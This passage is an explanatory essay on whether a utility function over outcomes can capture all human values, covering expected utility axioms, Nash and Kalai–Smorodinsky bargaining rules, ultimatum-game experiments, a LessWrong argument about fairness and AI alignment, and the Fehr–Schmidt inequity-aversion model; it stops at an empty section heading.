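# Whether human values can be represented fully by a utility function over outcomes

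## Utility functions, outcomes and bargaining games

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, so that a person prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe what people want. Classical decision theory assumes that one function can represent everything a person values, including fairness and other people's welfare as well as money and comfort.

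Bargaining is a good test of the assumption that a utility function over outcomes can fully represent human values. Two people who can both gain by cooperating usually have several ways to share the gain, and they rank those ways differently. Knowing everything each of them wants is therefore not enough to determine what they will agree on. People still reach agreements, often by appealing to a fairness norm, a shared rule about which division or procedure is acceptable. If a utility function cannot represent that norm, human values include something that a ranking of outcomes leaves out. Whether it can depends largely on what one means by an outcome.

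### Preferences and the utility theorem

To prefer A to B is to find A more desirable than B. Decision theory starts with preferences and derives numbers from them. If a person can rank a finite list of options, ties allowed, then we can give each option a number so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones. Any other numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well, so the numbers don't measure how much better one option is than another.

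To measure strength of preference, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern looked in 1944 at preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. If she would instead trade Bangkok for even a slim chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would be close to 0.

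This method assumes that people judge lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences fit that assumption. They used four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the person, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
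- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with that same probability and C otherwise, whatever C may be.

The theorem states that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the person does.

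Each axiom has critics. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who will swap A for B, and B for C, but who strictly prefers A to C, will pay a small sum to swap C back for A, ending up with the original option and less money. Completeness is less plausible when the options are very different. It is doubtful, for example, that everyone can rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10, which counts against continuity, although the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is probably the most criticised axiom. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles on which many people violate it without seeming irrational. It is also hard to reconcile with the wish to allot a prize by a fair procedure.

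The theorem doesn't limit what a person may care about or show that anyone has a utility function in their mind. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem in which the person's preferences determine the probabilities too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* records the objection that the resulting functions need not match the person's actual beliefs and desires. A function therefore represents someone's values here only in the sense that it ranks their options as they do.

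Preferences also don't determine the zero point or the size of the unit. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have to be 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The new numbers are four times the old ones plus one, and they represent the same preferences. In general, if *u* represents a person's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly measure the same temperatures with different zero points and units.

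Adding up two people's utilities, or asking which of them gained more, requires a further assumption about how one person's scale relates to the other's. Suppose two travellers rank the three cities alike and accept exactly the same lotteries, so that the same numbers fit both. One may be delighted to go to Cardiff, while the other considers it only the least bad of the three. The numbers don't capture this difference because they represent only the travellers' preferences, which are identical.

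### Narrow and wide outcomes

The theorem applies however outcomes are described, so it is easy to confuse the claim that a utility function over narrow outcomes can fully represent human values with the claim that one over wide outcomes can. A narrow outcome is who ends up with what, such as how much money each person gets. A wide outcome also includes how this came about, meaning the procedure, the available alternatives and people's intentions.

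Suppose Ann and Ben share 10 coins, and Ann ends up with 8 and Ben with 2. A narrow outcome includes only this division. A wide outcome also includes how it came about, such as whether Ann or a die chose the split and, if Ann did, whether she could have offered five each. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Sen (1997) uses the term "process significance" for preferences that depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. Sen treats such preferences as compatible with maximizing behavior.

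A narrow outcome includes everybody's coins, so a utility function over narrow outcomes can represent unselfish preferences. It can put weight on Ben's share as well as Ann's, or penalize a gap between them. Many economic models use functions that depend only on a person's own payoff, but the theorem does not require this.

The claim that some function over narrow outcomes fits a person's values is stronger than the claim that some function over wide outcomes does. Only the weaker claim can be true of Ben if he would take his 2 coins when a die produced the split, but would rather both got nothing when Ann chose it. A function over narrow outcomes would have to rank the 8–2 split above 0–0 for the die and below it for Ann, which is impossible because it gives each split only one number. A function over wide outcomes can give the two events separate numbers. But if outcomes are described finely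 enough, hardly any behaviour could count against the wide claim, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also raises about expected utility theory in general.

### The ultimatum game and the demand game

Game theorists study situations in which each person's result also depends on what others do. Two of their concepts, Pareto optimality and Nash equilibrium, matter for bargaining. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. If Ann and Ben are dividing 10 coins and each wants as many as possible, every split that hands out all 10 is Pareto-optimal, including 10 for Ann and none for Ben, but giving them 4 each and throwing 2 away is not. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

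In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, both get nothing. Suppose Ann proposes how to divide 10 coins with Ben. If Ben cares only about his own coins, he does better by accepting 1 coin than by rejecting it, so if Ann knows this and cares only about her own coins, she will offer him at most 1. Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2013) state that when players can divide the sum as finely as they like, the proposer takes everything in the only equilibrium that survives this backward reasoning.

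The game has many more Nash equilibria without backward reasoning. Suppose Ben's strategy is to reject anything below 4 coins and Ann offers 4. Ann cannot gain by offering less, because Ben would reject it, and Ben cannot gain by rejecting 4. These strategies form an equilibrium, even though Ben would have no reason to carry out his plan to refuse 3 coins if coins were all he wanted.

In the demand game, both players name a share at the same time, and each gets that share only if the two add up to no more than the 10 coins available. Backward reasoning doesn't help, because nobody moves first. If Ann names 7 and Ben names 3, Ann would lose a coin by naming 6 and lose everything by naming 8, and the same holds for Ben. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as are the other ten pairs of whole numbers that add up to 10, from 10–0 to 0–10. All eleven are Pareto-optimal. Both players naming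 10 is also an equilibrium, although both get nothing, because neither can do better by changing only their own demand.

The selection problem is the question of which of several equilibria or Pareto-optimal agreements the parties will reach. Crawford regards it as central to bargaining. Even if Ann and Ben know everything about the game and each other's preferences, Ann's best demand depends on what she expects Ben to demand, and his demand depends on what he expects her to demand. If their expectations are incompatible, they may lose everything they could have gained by agreeing.

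### Nash's bargaining problem and four rules

In a bargaining problem, the parties rank several Pareto-optimal agreements differently, and all of them do worse if they fail to agree. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave it the form that later work uses. He represents the problem as a set of points on a plane, leaving out offers, threats and arguments. Each point represents a feasible agreement, and its coordinates are the two players' utilities for that agreement. Another point, the disagreement point, gives their utilities if they fail to agree. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines the problem the same way, as a set of feasible utility pairs plus the payoffs of the status quo.

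Nash also counts a lottery between two feasible agreements as feasible, so on his view a fair bargain may be an agreement to toss a coin. The lottery's utilities lie on the straight line that joins the points for the two agreements.

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from every bargaining problem, using only the utilities. *Nash Bargaining*, an undated set of Stanford lecture slides, calls this restriction the complete information hypothesis, meaning that once both bargainers know the feasible set and the disagreement point, they have all the information they need to solve the problem.

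*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) gives an example in which Ann and Ben can settle on agreement X, worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben, or agreement Y, worth 2 to each. If they fail to settle, both get 0. They may also agree on a lottery that selects X with probability *p* and Y otherwise, which is worth 2 + 2*p* to Ann and 2 − *p* to Ben. X, Y and every lottery between them are Pareto-optimal, because a higher *p* always helps Ann and hurts Ben.

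The utilitarian rule picks the agreement with the largest sum of utilities. The sum is 4 + *p*, which is largest at X, so the rule picks X. The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over disagreement. Ben never gains more than Ann here, and his gain of 2 − *p* is largest at Y, so this rule picks Y.

Nash's rule picks the agreement with the largest product of the two players' gains. The product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*), which equals 4 at X, 4 at Y and 4.5 at its peak, where *p* is one half. The rule therefore picks an even mixture of X and Y, worth 3 to Ann and 1.5 to Ben. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) gives a fourth rule, which picks the Pareto-optimal point where the players' gains are in the same ratio as their best possible gains. Ann's best is 4 and Ben's is 2, so Ann should gain twice as much as Ben. This again happens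 at the even mixture, where each gets three quarters of their best possible gain.

The last column of the table below gives each rule's choice after a seemingly harmless change. All of Ben's utilities are multiplied by four, so X is worth (4,4) and Y is worth (2,8).

| Rule | What it looks for | Choice | Utilities (Ann, Ben) | Choice with Ben's utilities times four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | largest sum | X | (4, 1) | Y |
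| Egalitarian | largest gain for the player who gains less | Y | (2, 2) | X |
| Nash | largest product of gains | even mixture | (3, 1.5) | even mixture |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | gains in proportion to best possible gains | even mixture | (3, 1.5) | even mixture |

Ben has the same preferences after the change and would accept the same lotteries, yet the utilitarian and egalitarian rules swap recommendations. Both rules compare Ann's units with Ben's, and the utility theorem gives no way to do this. Someone who favours either rule has to base the comparison on something else, such as a judgement about how much each person's life would improve.

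The other two rules need no common scale, and they agree in this example because rescaling can make the problem symmetric between the players. If we divide Ann's utilities by 3 and Ben's by 1.5, X is worth (4/3, 2/3) and Y is worth (2/3, 4/3). Any rule that doesn't depend on the choice of scale, treats the players alike and wastes nothing must then pick the midpoint between X and Y.

Most bargaining problems have no such hidden symmetry, so Nash added a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that players who would choose some agreement from a large set still choose it after other agreements are removed. Only the product rule satisfies this condition together with the earlier ones. Roth later showed that the product rule still follows if the ban on waste is replaced by the weaker-looking requirement that both players gain from the agreement.

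Kalai and Smorodinsky also derived a unique solution, but from a different set of four axioms. Suppose Ann and Ben value each coin equally and share 10 coins, but Ben can hold at most 5. Nash's rule gives 5 to each, as it would without the limit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the coins in proportion to the most each person could have received, 10 for Ann and 5 for Ben, so Ann gets about 6.7 and Ben about 3.3. People disagree about whether options that nobody ends up choosing should affect what counts as fair, and the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* single out independence of irrelevant alternatives, which excludes their influence, as the controversial axiom. Crawford also argues that rationality does not really require ignoring the scale of utilities, and that ignoring it leaves no way to say that one bargainer needs the gain more.

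In one of Nash's own examples, two men, Bill and Jack, barter a few household objects. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Under the rule, this cannot count as a better deal for Bill, because the two men's utilities are on unrelated scales.

Ann and Ben may know each other's utilities exactly and still not know which option to choose. Ann can defend X because it produces the most total utility, Ben can defend Y because it gives each of them at least 2, and a third party can defend the coin toss. Their utilities already reflect any preference they have for equality. If each insists on their preferred rule, both get 0.

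Some economists have tried to close the gap using strategic analysis alone. In a model Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide something that loses value with each delay. Crawford explains that this game has only one equilibrium that survives backward reasoning. If a coin next round is worth 0.9 of a coin now, and each player wants only coins, the first proposer gets about 5.3 of the 10 coins and the other accepts about 4.7 at once. As the loss from delay shrinks, the shares approach those under Nash's rule.

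This model is a serious alternative to the idea that bargainers need a norm, because it derives a roughly even split from impatience. But it assumes a fixed schedule of offers, which most real negotiations lack, and Crawford calls the uniqueness of its equilibrium fragile. Crawford also finds Nash unclear on whether his rule predicts what bargainers will do or describes what would be reasonable for them to do.

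### Where fairness could sit

Suppose Ann offers Ben 2 of 10 coins in the ultimatum game, and Ben rejects the offer as unfair. There are at least three ways to account for this.

Fairness could be a taste included in Ben's utility function. On this view, he dislikes the 8–2 split enough to rank it below 0–0, and he turns it down much as he would turn down a meal he finds disgusting. If the taste concerns only who gets what, a function over narrow outcomes can represent it, and Ben should reject 8–2 no matter who or what produced it. If it concerns Ann's conduct, the function has to range over wide outcomes.

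Ben's apparent concern for fairness could instead be a tactic. He may want only coins, but refuse small offers to build a reputation that will bring him larger ones later, and talk about fairness because it is a respectable way to ask for more. His utility function then need not include fairness. Such behaviour should fade when the game is anonymous and played only once, at least among players who understand that nobody will remember what they did.

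Alternatively, fairness could be a rule outside the utility function that people use to judge which of several agreements to expect. In the demand game, Ann and Ben might both name 5 because each expects the other to name 5. In another town, two people who want coins just as much might settle on 7 for the elder and 3 for the younger. The utility functions are the same in both towns, so they cannot explain the difference. Stastny and colleagues note that game theorists sometimes define a norm as a device for selecting an equilibrium, and Crawford suggests that shared ideas of fairness can work as coordinating principles. On this account, Ben's refusal of 2 coins would enforce the rule, and a change in what people expect of each other should change the division even when every payoff stays the same.

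## The ultimatum game and the argument that fairness lies outside the utility function

If Ann and Ben care only about their own coins, the ultimatum game has a Nash equilibrium for each of the eleven ways to divide the 10 coins. In one, Ben refuses anything below 4 coins and Ann offers 4, and replacing 4 with any other whole number from 0 to 10 also gives an equilibrium. Apt and Simon (2022) describe these equilibria in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, for a version in which the proposer can keep any whole percentage of a good, from 0 to 100. In another equilibrium, Ann demands all 10 coins and Ben would reject any proposal, so both get nothing.

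Most of these equilibria depend on threats that Ben would not want to carry out. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection to rule out such threats. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves, and strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. After Ann's proposal, only Ben has a move left, so subgame perfection requires him to accept any offer of 1 coin or more. At an offer of 0 he is indifferent, so he may accept or reject it.

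That leaves two equilibria. In one, Ann keeps all 10 coins and Ben accepts every offer. In the other, Ann keeps 9 and Ben accepts every offer except 0. In Apt and Simon's version, the proposer keeps 100 or 99 percent. The payoffs determine the whole division except for the tenth coin. Ben's utility function doesn't determine what he does when he is offered nothing, so it doesn't determine whether Ann can safely keep that coin.

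Some theorists doubt subgame perfection because of its result in the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop the game or to let it continue. In the six-turn version that Apt and Simon describe, the players get 6 and 5 if neither ever stops, but only 1 and 0 if the first player stops immediately. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player stops immediately. The player with the last turn gains by stopping, so the other player gains by stopping one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. This objection is weaker in the ultimatum game, where Ann only has to predict one choice by Ben.

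### Dacyn's argument

Dacyn (2018), in *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, uses the ultimatum game to argue that a utility function cannot contain everything a person values. Dacyn is the pseudonym of a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post is short, and its author describes it as a report of strong intuitions. Some of the reasoning appears only in the author's answers to readers. Put together, the argument is as follows:

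1. The ultimatum game has many Pareto-optimal outcomes and no clear way to choose between them, so it is meaningless to ask what two perfectly rational players would do.
2. Real people do settle the game, and they use their notions of fairness to do it.
3. Fairness is one of the things people value.
4. A utility function is supposed to contain all of a person's values. If the payoffs are amounts of money and leave fairness out, they are not the players' full utilities, and the players are not in a true ultimatum game.
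5. If the payoffs do include fairness, the players are in a different game. That game can also have several equilibria, and the players still have to do something. They manage it because they care about something that the function does not yet include.

Dacyn concludes that human values are partly a feature of how people make decisions, not only a ranking of states of the world, and suggests that AI alignment may therefore need a different approach.

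The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because subgame perfection gives a nearly complete answer for two players who want only coins and know this about each other. Rejecting that answer requires an objection to backward reasoning, and the number of Pareto-optimal outcomes is not such an objection. The demand game suits the argument better because subgame perfection excludes none of its eleven divisions.

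The fifth step holds for some utility functions and fails for others. Suppose Ann and Ben play the demand game, and each counts every coin of difference between their shares as a quarter-coin loss. An 8–2 split is worth 6.5 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben, which is better for him than nothing. A 9–1 split is worth −1 to Ben, who would rather ask for too much and leave both with nothing. Seven of the eleven divisions, from 8–2 to 2–8, are still equilibria, so Ann and Ben's dislike of inequality narrows the range without selecting one division. They still rank those seven in opposite orders.

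Now suppose they count each coin of difference as a loss of three quarters of a coin. Ann values a 6–4 split in her favor at 4.5 and an even split at 5. Both players rank the even split first, so they have nothing left to bargain over. Once the function includes fairness, then, a further game remains only when the players' interests still conflict. That is probably the usual case, since few people would give up three coins of their own to close a gap of four.

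### The "true Prisoner's Dilemma"

Dacyn supports the argument with a second game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the usual story, two arrested criminals can each testify against the other for a shorter sentence.

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008) objects that this story doesn't describe the game it is meant to illustrate. Most people feel some sympathy for a confederate and some discomfort about betraying one, so they may well prefer mutual cooperation to getting away with a betrayal. If they do, their utilities are not those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. To remove the sympathy, Yudkowsky imagines that four billion people have a fatal disease. The only cure is a substance that humanity can produce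 only by working with a machine from another universe, and the machine cares only about how many paperclips exist there. The two sides have never met and will never meet again.

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | no lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the machine does, defecting saves a billion more people and produces two fewer paperclips. Readers are unlikely to feel that fairness to the machine outweighs those lives. Both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky doesn't say what humanity should do and ends by putting the question to readers who take pride in cooperating.

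In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the numbers in a payoff table are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate. Yudkowsky replied that the standard illustration fails to convey this. Another reader worked out the implications when each player's utility is a weighted average of both players' payoffs. If players put twice as much weight on their own payoff, a betrayal that gives the betrayer a utility of 5 and the victim a utility of 0 requires underlying payoffs of 10 and −5. If they weigh both payoffs equally, no payoffs can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players' utilities are always the same. Concern for others can therefore be part of the utilities, and whether a dilemma remains depends on how strong that concern is.

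Dacyn thinks that even in the paperclip version, the payoffs leave out some of Yudkowsky's values. In Dacyn's reading, Yudkowsky still wants to say that cooperating is right because of symmetry and hope, which are also human values. Dacyn therefore denies that a true Prisoner's Dilemma exists. Anyone who calls a situation a dilemma is asking people to resolve it with their values, but the payoffs are supposed to include those values already.

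A commenter replied that Yudkowsky never says in that post that cooperating is right. The comments there only partly support this, since Yudkowsky writes in them, "I didn't say I would defect." Dacyn answered that Yudkowsky does recommend cooperation when the two players' decisions are logically correlated, meaning that they reason so similarly that they will choose alike. But that recommendation doesn't require anyone to value symmetry. If the machine will do whatever humanity does, cooperating saves two billion people and defecting saves one billion, so someone who cares only about lives should cooperate. The dispute is about whether to take this correlation into account when choosing, and people with identical utility functions can disagree about that.

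Dacyn also suspects that people look for theories of rational choice that recommend cooperation because they would like rational players to cooperate. That may be true of some theorists, and their values would then affect which theory they accept. But this is a different claim from the one about the ultimatum game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so the players don't need fairness to choose between equilibria.

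### Objections from readers

The most direct objection in the comments is that anyone who wants fairness in the utility function can add it. Economists have often done so to explain why people reject low offers. Gueth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, observe that one can generally find preferences that fit experimental results after the fact, but call this "rather ad-hoc". Their point weakens the objection, because a function chosen to fit one set of results may not predict the next. It gives Dacyn little support, though, because Dacyn claims that any function would leave something out, however well it fitted.

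The same commenter argued that the ultimatum game is difficult because each player's best strategy depends on the other's, with no obvious way to end the regress, and that this has nothing to do with utility functions. Dacyn replied that players don't have to reason like this, since "you can literally just do something", as people do in real life. Dacyn added that it seems silly to call people irrational for this when the supposedly rational method is a calculation that never finishes. Both descriptions fit the demand game better than the ultimatum game, because in the ultimatum game Ben already knows Ann's offer when he replies and has nothing to predict.

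Another reader asked about the players' ability to model each other, which affects the result but isn't usually considered a value. Dacyn agreed that it matters and said that values outside the utility function play a role where the players can't model each other. This answer assumes that whatever determines the result in those cases is a value.

A further objection is that simple games are idealisations. People rarely meet the ultimatum game in its pure form, but researchers study it to learn about more complicated situations, much as physicists learn from imaginary frictionless surfaces. Some people also care very little about the other player. Dacyn answered that even two selfish people interact in a world full of human values, which inevitably affect how they deal with each other, and that the criticism applies to complicated games as well as simple ones. But the rarity or even absence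 of pure cases doesn't show that utilities are incomplete in the cases that do occur.

One commenter suggested that players who act fairly can end up with higher payoffs without valuing fairness for its own sake, because they reason better about what others will do. Dacyn asked how anyone could say that one player does better than another if the two have different values. That is a good question if "better" refers to utility, since the two players' scales are unrelated, but their coins can be compared directly. Ben will usually leave with more coins if he is known to refuse offers below 4 than if he is known to accept 1, and an observer can count the coins without knowing what he values.

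A reader later pointed out that game theorists usually treat games with several players as a separate subject and don't expect the solution to follow from how a single person maximizes utility. On this view, Dacyn had described a problem for one school of AI safety research and otherwise restated what game theorists already accept. Dacyn conceded that this might be so, citing a lack of familiarity with other approaches. The concession narrows the argument considerably, because game theorists can agree that utilities leave the selection problem open and still hold that each player's utility function contains all of that player's values.

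### Is whatever settles the choice a value?

Dacyn argues that utility functions are incomplete because they don't settle which equilibrium players choose. This argument needs the premise that whatever does settle the choice is a value. Without that premise, it shows only that utility functions don't determine what people do in games, and the functions could still represent everything people want.

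The premise is false if something other than a value can settle the choice, and a random device can. One reader of Yudkowsky's post, who saw no end to the reasoning about what the machine would do, proposed picking an action with a random number generator. The number it produced would settle the choice but would not be one of that reader's values.

People can also follow a norm because they expect others to follow it. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, and most would be just as happy if everyone kept to the right. If Ben names 3 coins in the demand game because he is sure that Ann will name 7, his belief and his desire for coins fully explain his choice. He may call the division fair, and the word may help them both remember it, even if neither cares about fairness.

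If Dacyn used "value" for anything that guides a person's choice, including habits and expectations, the premise would be true by definition. But the classical claim is about what people prefer, and expected utility theory has always kept beliefs separate from the utility function, as probabilities.

A mixed case is harder to classify. Ben may want to follow the local custom for its own sake and feel that he has done wrong if he breaks it. His wish is a value, and a function over wide outcomes can include it. But to choose, he would also need to know which division is customary, which is a fact about his town.

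One test of whether Ben values fairness is a decision that doesn't depend on what he expects Ann to do. His reply in the ultimatum game is such a decision if the two will never meet again and nobody else will hear of it. He knows the offer, he moves last, and he gives up 2 coins by refusing. If he understands the game and still refuses, he apparently prefers that both get nothing. A utility function can represent that preference, at least if it ranges over wide outcomes. The ultimatum game is therefore good evidence that people value fairness, but poor evidence that fairness lies outside the utility function. The reverse is true of the demand game, where utilities leave the division open and people may settle it by a shared expectation that none of them values.

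## Rejected offers and utility functions that include fairness

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the ultimatum game in 1982, and economists have studied how often people reject low offers ever since. The results led other economists to add a dislike of unequal payoffs, called inequity aversion, to the utility function. This addition is the most direct defence of the classical view, and it requires only narrow outcomes.

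### Offers and rejections

In earlier bargaining experiments, people usually met face to face and talked freely, so looks, trust and prior acquaintance could affect the result. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that Güth wanted to remove these influences and chose the simplest model of bargaining he could find, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

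The 21 pairs in the 1982 experiment divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk reports in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics* that 7 of the 21 proposers offered half and that the average offer was 37 percent. One responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4. When the experienced players played again after a week to reflect, the average offer fell to 32 percent and responders still rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

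Later experiments produced similar numbers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen's *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 percent of the sum, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, by Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, analysed 96 results, and a draft of the paper gives an average offer of 41.5 percent. Results vary somewhat between societies. Güth and Kocher report that responders usually accept almost all offers of 40 to 50 percent, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent.

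The offers alone are weak evidence that proposers value fairness, because given how responders behave, a proposer who wants only money does best by offering about 40 percent or half. Researchers can separate generosity from caution with the dictator game, in which the second player must accept whatever the first gives. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, describe a 1994 comparison of the two games by Robert Forsythe and colleagues. In the ultimatum game, 65 percent of proposers dividing $5 offered half or more. Only 21 percent of dictators dividing the same amount did so, and 36 percent gave nothing. Fear of rejection therefore explains much of what proposers offer.

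Fear of rejection doesn't explain all of this giving, since most dictators still gave something. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) note in their review, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, that proposers in the ultimatum game also tend to offer more than they think they need to avoid rejection.

The rejections are better evidence, because a responder has nothing to gain from refusing money in an anonymous game played once. Responders also seem to care how their share compares with the proposer's, not only how large it is. In a 1995 experiment by Paul Straub and Keith Murnighan, 29 of 45 people would accept one cent when they didn't know how much the proposer had to divide. When they knew the sum, only 11 would.

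### Larger stakes

Most of these experiments used small sums. Half of the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected came from games over $10 or less, and a person may refuse $2 out of annoyance but accept $2,000. If fairness is a taste, people should weigh it against their other tastes and reject unfair offers less often when rejection costs them more money.

Early tests found that raising the stakes had little effect. In 1990 Colin Camerer compared games over $12 and $120 and found nearly the same offers, 39 and 38 percent. To raise the stakes further, researchers went to countries with lower wages. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1995) describes an experiment in Indonesia with sums of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending. In that version, responders were as willing to reject a given percentage at high stakes as at low ones. But Karagözoğlu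 and Urhan report that in the version published in 1999, acceptance rose with the stakes, so the experiment doesn't clearly show whether higher stakes make responders more willing to accept.

In Slovakia, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth had people play ten rounds of the ultimatum game with changing partners for 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' wages. Inexperienced players behaved alike at all three levels. Over all ten rounds, however, responders rejected 17.1 percent of offers at the lowest stakes, 12.1 percent at the middle stakes and 8.8 percent at the highest.

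In all these studies, proposers rarely make very low offers, so researchers see few replies to them. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) designed the experiment in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* to produce low offers. They recruited 458 people in eight villages in northwest India and explained to the proposers why a responder who wants money should accept even a tiny offer. As a result, 88 percent of the offers were below 30 percent of the sum to be divided. The sums ranged from 20 rupees, about an hour and a half's pay, to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours' pay.

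In one version of the experiment, responders rejected 46 percent of offers at stakes of 20 rupees, 36 percent at 200, 20 percent at 2,000 and none at 20,000. A blog post about the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports one rejection in 24 games at the highest stakes. Responders rejected fewer offers as the stakes rose, even though proposers offered them smaller shares.

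This fits the classical view well. Refusing a fifth of 20 rupees costs a villager about twenty minutes' pay, while refusing a fifth of 20,000 rupees costs about 320 hours' pay. Someone who weighs money against fairness should refuse the first offer more readily than the second. A strict rule against accepting unfair offers would have led to refusals however large the stakes. But the evidence at the highest stakes comes from few games, and the proposers' instructions were unusual.

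### The Fehr–Schmidt function

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function with two kinds of discomfort, one from having less than someone else and one from having more. If Ben receives *b* coins and Ann receives *a* coins, Ben's utility is:

- *b* − α(*a* − *b*) if Ann has more than Ben
- *b* − β(*b* − *a*) if Ben has more than Ann

The parameter α measures how much Ben minds each coin he is behind, and β measures how much he minds each coin he is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, no greater than α and less than 1. People therefore mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and nobody would throw away a coin just to reduce a lead. If α and β are both 0, Ben cares only about his own coins.

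Suppose α is 1 and Ann offers Ben 2 of the 10 coins. Accepting would leave him 6 coins behind her, so the offer is worth 2 − 6 = −4 to him. Rejection is worth 0, so he rejects. He would accept the same offer if α were below one third.

The smallest share Ben will accept follows from the same comparison. Let the whole sum be 1 and Ben's share be *s*, which is less than half. Ann gets 1 − *s*, so Ben is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

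*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0.

Solving for *s* gives *s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α). If α is 1, Ben needs at least one third of the sum. As α grows, the smallest share he will accept approaches one half but never reaches it, because an even split leaves no gap between the shares for him to dislike.

If Ann is ahead, each coin she gives to Ben costs her one coin and closes the gap by two, so she gains from giving if 2β is greater than 1, meaning β is above one half. She would then offer Ben half even if he had no power to refuse. If β is below one half, she would keep everything in a dictator game and make offers in the ultimatum game only because Ben might refuse.

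People differ in how much they mind inequality, so Fehr and Schmidt assumed four types. *On Inequity Aversion* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2009) restates the proportions of each type. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula if proposers know these proportions and responders accept offers when they are indifferent.

| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Best offer as proposer |
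|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 44% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% | 50% |

A selfish proposer, for example, could offer 44 percent and keep 56 percent for certain. Offering 33 percent would leave the proposer 67 percent if the responder accepted, and a 90 percent chance of acceptance makes that worth 60 percent on average. Offering 25 percent would be worth only 45 percent on average, because four in ten responders would refuse.

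With these proportions, the model predicts an average offer of about 43 percent, close to the 40 percent that Oosterbeek and colleagues found. But it predicts that responders will reject only about 3 percent of offers, and the actual rate is 16 percent. Real proposers probably misjudge what responders will accept. The model also predicts that 30 percent of responders would accept any positive offer, but acceptance rates are close to zero when offers are very low.

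Stakes are also a problem, because the formula α/(1 + 2α) does not contain the sum of money. Ben should therefore need the same percentage of 20 rupees as of 20,000, and a constant α cannot explain the fall in rejections in India. Karagözoğlu and Urhan suggest letting the parameters depend on the stakes. Another solution is to limit how much a person can suffer from unfairness, so that enough money always outweighs it. Either change keeps the function within narrow outcomes but gives up a simple formula with fixed parameters.

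### Other ways to write the taste

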